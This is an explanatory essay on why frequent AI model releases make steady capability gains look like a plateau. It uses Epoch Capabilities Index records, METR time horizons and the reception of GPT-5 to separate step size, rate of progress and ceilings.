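# Frequent model releases, flat-looking graphs and the pace of AI progress

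## What does it mean to say that AI progress looks flat?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now release models so often that each one tends to improve only a little on the last, and many people conclude that AI progress has slowed or stopped. In *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in August 2025, Nathan Lambert wrote that progress on evaluations (the tests used to compare models) "has felt slowed" because releases are so frequent and each step is smaller. He considered the overall trend line "still very positive", since many small steps add up to a large change.

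Lambert's remark distinguishes how progress feels from how fast it is. The word "plateau" blurs this distinction. People use it to mean that the newest model is only slightly better than its predecessor, that progress has slowed over a year or two, or that the technology is near its limit. These claims need different evidence, and much of the disagreement over whether AI has stalled comes from confusing them.

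### Terms and measures

A model is a trained AI system, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, and its release is when the developer opens it to outside users. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The frontier is the best score any released model has reached by a given date. A release that beats every earlier one on a given measure is a record, and the gain from one record to the next is a step. The rate is the gain per unit of calendar time, regardless of how many releases it took.

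Two measures come up often in this debate. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which gives each model a single score for general capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch intends a ten-point gain to mean the same anywhere on it, so a steeper line on a graph of scores over time means faster progress.

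A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. METR, the evaluation organisation behind the measure, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it expresses how difficult a task the model can manage, and that a two-hour horizon does not mean the model works unattended for two hours.

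ECI scores from 2025 show how the terms apply. In a table from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 (April), o3-pro 148.8 (June) and GPT-5 150 (August). All three were records, with steps of about 2 points and a little over 1 point between them. xAI's Grok 4 came out in July at 147.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed in November at 149.9. Neither was a record, because each scored below a model that was already out. Differences of a point or two are well within the uncertainty. For example, Epoch's range for o3-pro runs from 146.9 to 153.7.

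A release can also matter a great deal to its developer without advancing the frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 on the ECI. That was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February, but the score only matched that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first.

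Progress on the ECI is measured in points per year. The time horizon has grown exponentially, so people usually quote its doubling time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. Such figures depend on the tasks used to measure them. When METR (2026) switched to a new version of its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which is a faster rate. The switch lowered some time-horizon estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5.

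### Smaller steps, a slower rate and a ceiling

The claims that "plateau" can stand for are these:

- Smaller steps: each record beats the last by less than earlier records did.
- A slower rate: the frontier gains less per year than it used to.
- A ceiling: the frontier has come close to a level that it will not pass, at least with present methods.

The gains between successive records can shrink even while the rate of progress rises and no ceiling is near. Suppose, for example, that a benchmark has no maximum score and that records on it arrive at even intervals within each year.

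| Year | Time between records | Step | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 points | 12 points a year |
| 2 | 6 months | 7 points | 14 points a year |
| 3 | 3 months | 4 points | 16 points a year |
| 4 | 1 month | 1.5 points | 18 points a year |

A user who compares each new model with the previous one finds that each improvement in year 4 is an eighth as large as the one in year 1. Someone who checks only once a year finds that the annual gain has grown by half. Both are right, because the rate of progress is the size of each improvement divided by the time between releases. The improvements shrank by a factor of 8, while the time between releases shrank by a factor of 12.

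Steps of the same size can also hide a slowdown. If developers had kept to steps of 12 points but taken two years over each, every launch would have looked as impressive as before while the rate halved. One large step doesn't establish that progress has sped up, either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record and more than the earlier trend would have predicted. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the jump notable but cautioned that it was "just one data point".

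A falling rate of improvement, even a well-measured one, does not establish that there is a ceiling. Suppose two technologies each gain 10 points in their first year and 5 in their second. One then gains 10/3 points, 10/4, 10/5 and so on, so its rate falls forever, but its total eventually passes any level, though very slowly. The other halves its gain every year, and its total never exceeds 20 points. After four years the totals are 20.8 and 18.8, and the noise in real scores would make it very hard to tell which technology was which. Anyone who argues for a ceiling therefore also needs some reason to think that the sources of improvement are running out.

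Most such reasons concern scaling, the practice of training larger models on more data with more computing power. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) relays the finding of Stanford's long-running study of AI that scaling is hitting limits. People suspected this at least as early as 2024, when TIME looked into a possible slowdown. An Anthropic spokesperson told TIME that the company had seen no deviation from scaling laws, the regularities that link the size of a training run to the quality of the resulting model. Anthropic sells models, so it is not a neutral source. But even if the Stanford study is right, scaling is one method, and its limits would limit AI progress only if no other method took over.

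Developers have had another method to draw on since September 2024, when the first reasoning model was released. Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, largely by reinforcement learning. Developers set the model tasks, score its attempts and adjust it to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. According to Bogaart and colleagues, ECI scores have risen faster since developers added reasoning.

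Some forecasters have predicted slower progress without predicting a ceiling. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The essay also took the current rate to suggest a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, so the slowdown it predicted was hardly a ceiling. Lambert's outlook in 2025 was similar. He expected benchmark gains to come a bit more slowly because the easy improvements were gone, but he saw no "clear walls in performance" for the next 6 to 18 months.

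Other writers were less careful when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and disappointed many of them. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes one reaction, "We are seeing the plateau", which draws a conclusion about the whole technology from one small step. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport went from a product that seemed "just fine" to the question in his title, which is about a ceiling. Transformer's headline denies that the rate of progress had fallen, so one could accept it and still think Newport's question was worth asking.

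Measurements from the same month roughly resemble the invented table. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and around 210 days historically. By that measure, progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, although Greenblatt noted that the year had brought no "very large jumps". He did not find this especially fast. He had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by then, but they were still far shorter (METR puts GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes). A well-informed observer can therefore be disappointed by a year in which progress sped up, if he had thought a larger increase possible.

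### Who plans by the rate

Suppose a developer or government needs twelve months to put a safeguard in place. It has to prepare for the gain over those twelve months, which is 18 points in year 4 of the invented table. The most recent launch showed a gain of 1.5 points, so anyone who took that as a guide to the coming year would underestimate the gain by a factor of twelve.

Developers already tie some of their commitments to the speed of progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a METR investigation of whether Anthropic had reached it. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range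 from 1.3 times, a modest change, to 3 times, an enormous one. The size of the gap between one Claude model and the next would not have shown whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

OpenAI tracks a different indicator, the share of research tasks that its AI agents complete on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that this share, for tasks of two to four hours, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. It argues that all AI labs should be required to track and publish such figures.

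The same concern has reached the debate over legislation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published two essays under the title *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the second sets out what he thinks an AI law should contain. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI offered one possible measure of pace, the perplexity of its base models over time, which is how badly each model predicts text before the later stages of training. Whether or not that measure is a good one, a rule about pace has to measure progress per unit of time. A rule based on the size of each step would be easy to evade, since a developer could make every step smaller by releasing more often.

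Forecasters depend most directly on the rate of progress. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, describes all forecasting as extending past trend lines, and by that standard GPT-5 was no surprise, because it landed about where the lines pointed. But such a forecast is only as good as the trend line it extends. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that influential forecasts extend METR's benchmark trend to real work, where data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied. This objection is about the rate, and it is more serious than any complaint about a single launch. If Naam is right, benchmark results can improve quickly while usefulness at work grows slowly, so forecasters have to say which of the two they are predicting.

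The public mostly encounters AI progress one release at a time. *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, a November 2026 roundup from PYMNTS, begins with "The frontier changed hands again this week" and also covers new models from Meta, Thinking Machines Lab and Baidu. According to a TIME article on why progress has become harder to see, everyday users still run into invented facts and basic reasoning errors, and both the public and policymakers may tune out advances they cannot observe first-hand.

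Some launches are poorly received for good reason. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* credited the model with very high intelligence but found that most users disliked it, chiefly because it was poor at working out what they wanted. Their complaint about the product was valid, but it didn't measure how much frontier AI had advanced over the preceding year.

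## Why do frequent releases make steady progress feel like a plateau?

The average step between records equals the rate of progress multiplied by the average time between records, so at a steady rate the steps get smaller as records come more often. On the ECI, the frontier gains about 15 points a year, and those gains have reached the public in steps of about 2 points.

### Twelve steps in 635 days

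The September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's ECI contains 13 records, from OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch refits the index as new results come in, so scores differ a little between editions (o3-pro scores 147.5 here and 148.8 in another). The steps below come from the unrounded scores.

| Record | Release date | ECI | Step | Days since last record |
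|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | | |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
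| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |

The frontier rose 25.8 points in the 635 days from the first of these to the last. On average, each of the 12 steps added 2.2 points and took 53 days, a rate of 14.9 points a year. The line that Epoch fits through the records rises 14 points a year. Single steps are a poor guide to the yearly rate. OpenAI's o3 gained 2.4 points 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, a pace of 55 points a year. Then o3-pro took 55 days to add half a point, a pace of 3 points a year.

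A gain of 2.2 points is also close to the smallest difference the index can detect. Epoch gives each score a 90% interval, typically 2 to 3 points either side, and only o1's interval lies entirely above that of the previous record. (GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch fixes its score at 150, but 150 lies inside the intervals of both its neighbours.) Records generally have to be two to four places apart before their intervals stop overlapping. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's interval ends at 155.1, and the first later record whose interval starts above that is GPT-5.4 Pro, at 156.1. The gain over the whole run is clear, since o1-mini's interval ends at 138.0 and Fable 5's begins at 159.3.

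Overlapping intervals can make neighbouring records look harder to tell apart than they are. A comparison depends on the error in the difference between two scores, and some errors cancel in that difference. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together and estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of the models tested on it. If the fit overestimates a benchmark's difficulty, every model that did well on it scores too high, but the gap between two such models hardly changes.

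If each score has an error of ±2.5 points and the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in the difference is 2.5 × √(2(1 − ρ)). This is 3.5 points if the errors are independent, 2.2 if ρ is 0.6 and 1.6 if ρ is 0.8. An average step is larger than this error only if the correlation is above about 0.6. The errors for two models from different companies, tested on partly different benchmarks, may well be less correlated than that. Models with close scores do sometimes swap places between editions. In a July 2026 analysis, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, so Fable 5 was not a record at that point.

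OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, with an ECI of 126.2, and no model beat it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024. The frontier had risen 0.3 points in 352 days. Epoch's table includes more than 50 models from those months, but none of them set a record. This was the flattest stretch in the data and also the one with the fewest records. GPT-5 Pro also raised the frontier by 0.3 points in October 2025, but it did so 61 days after the previous record, in a year when the frontier gained 12 points. Someone who looked only at the size of the step could not have told which of the two periods was flat.

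Some of this follows from how the frontier is defined. It rises only when a model sets a record, so a year without one has to look flat. The 0.3 figure is also uncertain, since the 90% interval for each of the two models spans more than six points. The flat year also followed an unusually large jump. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes GPT-4 as an outlier at launch. If so, the 352 days partly measure how long its rivals needed to catch up.

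### How often new models arrive

No model since GPT-4 has led for nearly as long. By Epoch AI's count, 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they kept it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was o1's, at 98 days (104 by the dates in the September edition). Epoch counts any gain in the central estimate, however small, as a change of leader. It notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant gains.

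Counts of model launches differ on whether releases are speeding up. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), the investor Tunguz used the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, and found that the major labs had released about 20 models a month since November 2025, with no upward trend. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted only flagship models and major versions, and found that releases were speeding up at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at Google, Meta or DeepSeek. By mid-2026, its annual rates were 6 releases for Anthropic and 5 for OpenAI. With numbers that small, one disputed model can change the result. For instance, SwiftAlerts lists no frontier model from Meta after April 2025, but Epoch's table includes Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026, with a score of 152.6, well above Meta's earlier models.

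The figures below are a recount of the releases in Epoch's dated table by a single rule. Each is the number of separate days on which a company released at least one model in the table. The number in brackets includes only those days on which the company beat its own previous best score, which excludes most smaller variants and minor updates. Google's figures cover its Gemini and PaLM models.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 13 August |
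|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 (1) | 8 (5) | 10 (5) | 6 (3) |
| Anthropic | 3 (2) | 4 (3) | 6 (5) | 7 (4) |
| Google | 2 (2) | 4 (3) | 11 (4) | 5 (2) |

The three companies together had 8 release days in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 27 in 2025. They had 18 in the first seven and a half months of 2026, a pace of about 29 a year, so the total has roughly levelled off, much as Tunguz found. Anthropic sped up from 6 in 2025 to a pace of about 11 a year in 2026, while OpenAI's pace hardly changed and Google's fell. The recount therefore supports half of what SwiftAlerts found. It probably exaggerates the growth since 2023, because Epoch scores only models with at least four benchmark results and the early years have gaps, including the first Claude, which SwiftAlerts counts.

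The number of brackets grows more slowly, from 5 in 2023 to 11, then 14, then a pace of about 15 a year. The difference is clearest at Google, where only four of the 11 release days in 2025 raised the company's own best score. Most of the others brought smaller Flash models, and one brought an update of Gemini 2.5 Pro that scored below the March version.

Records for the whole field have not become more frequent since 2024. There was one in 2023, six in 2024, seven in 2025 and four in 2026 up to mid-August. The interval between records shortened most in early 2024, when rivals caught up with GPT-4. Since then, mainly the number of launches that set no record has grown. Epoch's table lists about 120 models from September 2024 to 9 June 2026, and about one in nine set a record. It lists another 20 models over the nine weeks after Claude Fable 5, and none set a record.

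Many of these launches are catch-up releases, which bring a company to a level another company had already reached. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Such a launch can be a large advance for its developer and for people who want to run a model themselves, but it offers no new capabilities to someone who already uses the best closed model.

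### Why developers release more often

Part of the reason is probably that developers build large models in stages. The costly first stage, pre-training on a huge body of text, produces a base model, and later stages teach it to reason, follow instructions and use tools. A developer can continue the later stages and release the result whenever it has improved enough, without paying for a new base model each time.

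Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give some support for this in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They wrote in October 2025 that recent gains had come largely without larger training runs. One of their examples was the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, which had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of that year. They were writing about the source of the gains, though, not release schedules. Outsiders mostly have to guess which of the many models with a decimal point in their names share a base model.

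Sometimes a developer discloses that two releases share a base model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do, The Decoder reports, and Fable 5 adds safeguards for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on the same day at the same price. Each pair appears as two models in a list of releases, though Anthropic had made only one advance.

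Developers also add to the number of releases by offering a model in several tiers. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, with ECI scores of 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2, none of which set a record. TecAdmin counts eight new models from four developers in ten days of November 2026, with prices from $1.50 to $8 per million tokens of input (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

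Demand for cheaper models is strong. According to Tunguz, 84% of the tokens processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many companies' models, go to models well short of the best available. The six models that carry most of that traffic deliver about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. OpenRouter's data excludes requests sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so 84% is likely too high for the market as a whole. Even so, a developer can earn money from a release that doesn't advance the frontier. This fits Lambert's 2025 prediction in Interconnects that abilities would develop more slowly than products.

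Tiers also make the records smaller. Five of the 13 records in the table are "Pro" versions of OpenAI models. Without them, the frontier would still have gone from o1-mini to Fable 5, but in 10 steps averaging 2.6 points and 64 days. Fable 5 would have beaten the previous record by 3.8 points instead of 0.8.

Competition gives developers a reason to launch as soon as they can. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026. TecAdmin writes that OpenAI "answered" the other two, but OpenAI's models came only eight days after Anthropic's. That is far too little time to train a model, so the rivalry can have affected little more than the launch date. If a developer launches early to compete, the new model comes sooner after the last one and improves on it by less, but the research goes no faster.

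SwiftAlerts also considers an explanation from the AI commentator Ethan Mollick, that each release may help the next one arrive sooner. Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write the software that trains and tests the next Claude, and OpenAI's engineers use its coding tool Codex in the same way. SwiftAlerts concedes that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern. A count of releases therefore can't show which explanation is right. If AI is speeding up the research, the rate of progress should rise, and each release's improvement need not get smaller as releases become more frequent. If companies have only decided to ship more often, the rate stays the same and each improvement shrinks in proportion to the time between releases.

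### Comparing each model with last month's best

How large a new model's improvement looks depends on which older model it is compared with. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.8 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro, which was then seven weeks old. It scored 4.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous best model, released 12 days earlier, and 15.4 points more than o3, the best model available exactly a year earlier. Only the last comparison covers enough time to be much use for judging the pace of progress.

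Launch coverage tends to compare a new model with a recent rival or predecessor. The Decoder headlined its Fable 5 story with a 5.7 percent performance gain for twice the cost. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, an analysis carried by OODA Loop found "similar performance" to the eight-week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of many benchmarks. On the ECI, the two models differed by roughly five points or more, so the size of the gain depended on the choice of index as well as the choice of predecessor. Such comparisons are useful to a buyer deciding whether to switch.

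The visible steps shrink further when several companies are near the frontier. Suppose three equally good companies each improve their best model by 6 points every six months, with evenly staggered launches. The frontier then gains 2 points every two months. Someone who follows the whole field sees 2-point steps, while a customer who stays with one company sees 6-point steps, although the rate is 12 points a year for both.

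Lambert made this point in 2025 when he wrote that multiple companies were filling in the shape of one trend line. The effect also appears on the ECI, but it is smaller than in the invented case because OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records. Google's two records each split a larger OpenAI step. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided the 4.4 points between o1 and o3 into 2.0 and 2.4, and Gemini 3 Pro divided the 4.8 points between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro into 2.8 and 2.0. A customer who used only Anthropic's models from October 2024 to June 2026 would have seen nine improvements averaging 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for the frontier, partly because Anthropic was catching up.

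All of this is arithmetic on published scores, but it is only a plausible conjecture that people form their impression of progress by comparing each launch with the one before. Lambert was describing how progress had felt. Bengio and colleagues describe something related, which they call normalization. Abilities that would have been startling a year earlier become "footnotes in product updates", and this makes it hard to keep a calibrated view of how fast capabilities are growing. They have followed the field closely for years, but they were giving an opinion and had not measured anyone's beliefs.

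The volume of news may also contribute. In *AI #196*, published in late November 2026, Zvi, who covers AI every week, wrote that the release of GPT-6.2 had been "lost in all this", amid a run of mathematical proofs by AI and a fall in the stock market. This suggests that a flagship launch can now pass with little notice, but one writer's remark about one busy week doesn't show that readers in general have stopped noticing progress.

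A rival explanation is that the gains on benchmarks mostly concern work that ordinary users never ask for. This would leave people just as unimpressed, but someone could test the two explanations by studying people who return to AI after a year away. If progress feels slow because users compare each model with last month's, returning users should notice a large improvement that daily users missed. If the gains lie outside everyday tasks, returning users should be about as unimpressed as everyone else.

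Comparing consecutive releases could hide a slowdown as easily as it hides progress. If the rate of progress halved while new record scores still came every 53 days, the average gain between records would fall from 2.2 points to 1.1. Both gains are smaller than the usual error in a single score, and a user who tried each new model for an afternoon would probably not notice the difference.

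## What did the launch of GPT-5 show?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and within days several publications were asking whether AI had stalled. GPT-5 scored 2.5 points higher on the ECI than o3-pro, released 58 days earlier, and 24 points higher than GPT-4, released 29 months earlier. Most people who called GPT-5 a failure were comparing it with models released shortly before it, while most of its defenders were comparing it with much older models.

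### A name to live up to

Many people expected GPT-5 to be another leap like the ones between earlier models in the series. In Wildeford's account, GPT-2 astounded people in 2019 by writing coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could follow instructions to some extent, and GPT-4 did well on a bar exam and was a real help to programmers. Each was also roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

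OpenAI struggled to build GPT-5. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4, and the newsletter Understanding AI describes GPT-4.5 as the model everyone had expected to be called GPT-5. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, five points below o1, which was then ten weeks old. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5 would be a system that combined much of the company's technology, including o3, so that users would no longer have to choose between models. This plan would simplify the product but gave little reason to expect a leap in capability.

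Gary Marcus's *Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* (2025) collects several of Altman's statements. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Before the launch, he posted a Star Wars image of the Death Star, and on the livestream he compared GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

### The launch and how people read it

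GPT-5 consisted of a fast model for everyday questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. According to Garrison Lovely in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, it was also much cheaper than GPT-4, at $3.44 per million tokens compared with $37.50.

The launch went badly. Lambert, in Interconnects, mentions mislabelled charts and bugs in the live demonstrations. OpenAI also withdrew its older models without warning, and more than 4,000 users petitioned to get GPT-4o back. Zvi says that the router was broken at first and that many people judged GPT-5 by its fast model when they should have tried the reasoning one. Wildeford estimates that about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, and the free tier did not seem to include extended reasoning. First impressions therefore depended heavily on which model answered.

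*Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) quotes one AI researcher who called the launch "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting." Marcus was more critical. He granted that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" but found it barely better than xAI's month-old Grok 4, and worse on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. It still made familiar mistakes in chess, reasoning and images. He took this as evidence that scaling alone would not lead to AGI.

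Newport attributed the disappointment to the limits of pre-training. He argued that it had produced the gains in GPT-3 and GPT-4, but that scaling it up further brought diminishing returns. Companies then turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. He compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. On this account, scores on specific benchmarks would keep rising, but the large leaps in practical ability were over.

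Lambert and Wildeford both thought GPT-5 was on trend. Lambert called it a solid step and "nothing like a step change". Wildeford had forecast a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes was well within that range. Lovely objected that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, while remembering GPT-4 as an advance on much older technology.

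The gloomier reading spread quickly in Washington. Lovely quotes Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, who was struck by how many people there already assumed GPT-5 had failed. Lovely also notes that President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China soon after his AI adviser, David Sacks, declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong. Zvi shared the worry but doubted that GPT-5 had caused the policy, because the administration had already spent months pursuing market share for American chips.

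### Most of the gain had already arrived

Epoch AI's September 2026 table shows how OpenAI's releases divided up the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain over previous row | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 2.6 | 11% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 13.9 | 58% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 | 18% |
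| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 10% |

About nine-tenths of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had reached the public before the launch. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the total gain could be anywhere from 20 to 29 points. Even the low figure exceeds the 13 points between GPT-4 and the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released in June 2023. Lovely recalls that early ChatGPT users who upgraded from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 were astonished. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the launch would have brought a larger jump than the one those users saw.

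The name was therefore a large part of the problem. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI should probably have given the name GPT-5 to o1. The table supports this, since o1 alone brought more than half of the gain. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Zvi quotes, argued that the jump from April 2024 to April 2025 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The frontier rose 19.5 points between GPT-4 Turbo and o3, which came out almost exactly a year apart. Epoch's table starts in 2023, so it can't show how big the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was.

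Comparing GPT-5 with o3 and o3-pro was still useful. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people thought reinforcement learning might make reasoning models improve extremely fast over the following year. Wildeford pointed out that if they were right, GPT-5 should have been far better than o3, and it wasn't. A small improvement over a recent model is good evidence against a very rapid takeoff but poor evidence of a plateau, since a gain of 2.5 points in 58 days was close to the usual rate.

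### Was the jump to GPT-4 bigger?

Many critics made a more careful claim, that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. New Scientist reported this for "many benchmarks", and when Lovely asked which ones, its reporter named two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. But GPT-4's scores left only 14 points to gain on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval, so no later model could have matched GPT-4's gains on either test.

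For each generation, Epoch AI instead chose benchmarks that AI researchers had cited widely at the time, especially ones on which the older model had struggled. For GPT-5 these included GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and two sets of competition mathematics problems. Epoch found large gains in both generations.

This method has its own bias, because a test on which the old model does badly leaves plenty of room for the new one to improve. Large gains were therefore likely both times, and the method is better at showing that GPT-5 was a big advance than at ranking the two advances. Epoch called its approach naive and the choice of benchmarks subjective. It also warned that counting percentage points treats a rise from 90% to 95% as equal to one from 50% to 55%, although the first is arguably harder. Epoch probably understated GPT-5's gain, because it had no results for the original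 GPT-4 on three of the tests and used later versions, one of them from April 2024.

The time horizon avoids some of these problems because it has no maximum score. By Epoch's figures, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Lovely saw a relative slowdown in similar figures, but noted that the second gap between releases was five months shorter. Adjusting for the shorter gap removes the slowdown, because a 36-fold gain in 34 months means a doubling every 6.6 months, and a 25-fold gain in 29 months means a doubling every 6.2 months.

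The apparent speed-up is too small to mean much, though. METR's estimate for GPT-5 ranged from 1 hour to 4.5 hours, so the second gain could have been from about 11-fold to 50-fold. Epoch concluded that both gains fit the long-term trend.

### A smaller model than the name implied

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that OpenAI very likely used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5. No earlier model in the series had been trained with less computing power than its predecessor.

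Epoch's explanation is that new reasoning methods made post-training far more effective. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. With the new methods, a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and training data, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding.

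These estimates cover only the final training run. Epoch thought OpenAI had probably used more computing power to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments were included, because its yearly spending on research computing had grown from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

OpenAI had not scaled GPT-5 up, so its launch is weaker evidence about scaling than Marcus took it to be. GPT-4.5 was the better test, and its weak results give him and Newport some support. Epoch says post-training gave better returns at the time, which partly supports the objection that OpenAI would have made GPT-5 bigger if bigger models had been worth building. But OpenAI's choice doesn't show that pre-training had reached its limit, because a company will also choose the cheaper of two methods when both still work.

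### The predictions fifteen months later

Newport had asked whether the AI of August 2025 was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". On benchmarks the answer is no. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, puts the ECI frontier in November 2026 at 174, the score of Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, so the frontier covered the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 again in 15 months, about half the time. Fable 5.2 alone accounts for five of those points, and without it the gain is still 19. (Globaia's edition of the index has GPT-4 at 122, which would make the earlier gain 28 points. The later rate would still be well above the earlier one, at about 19 points a year against 12.)

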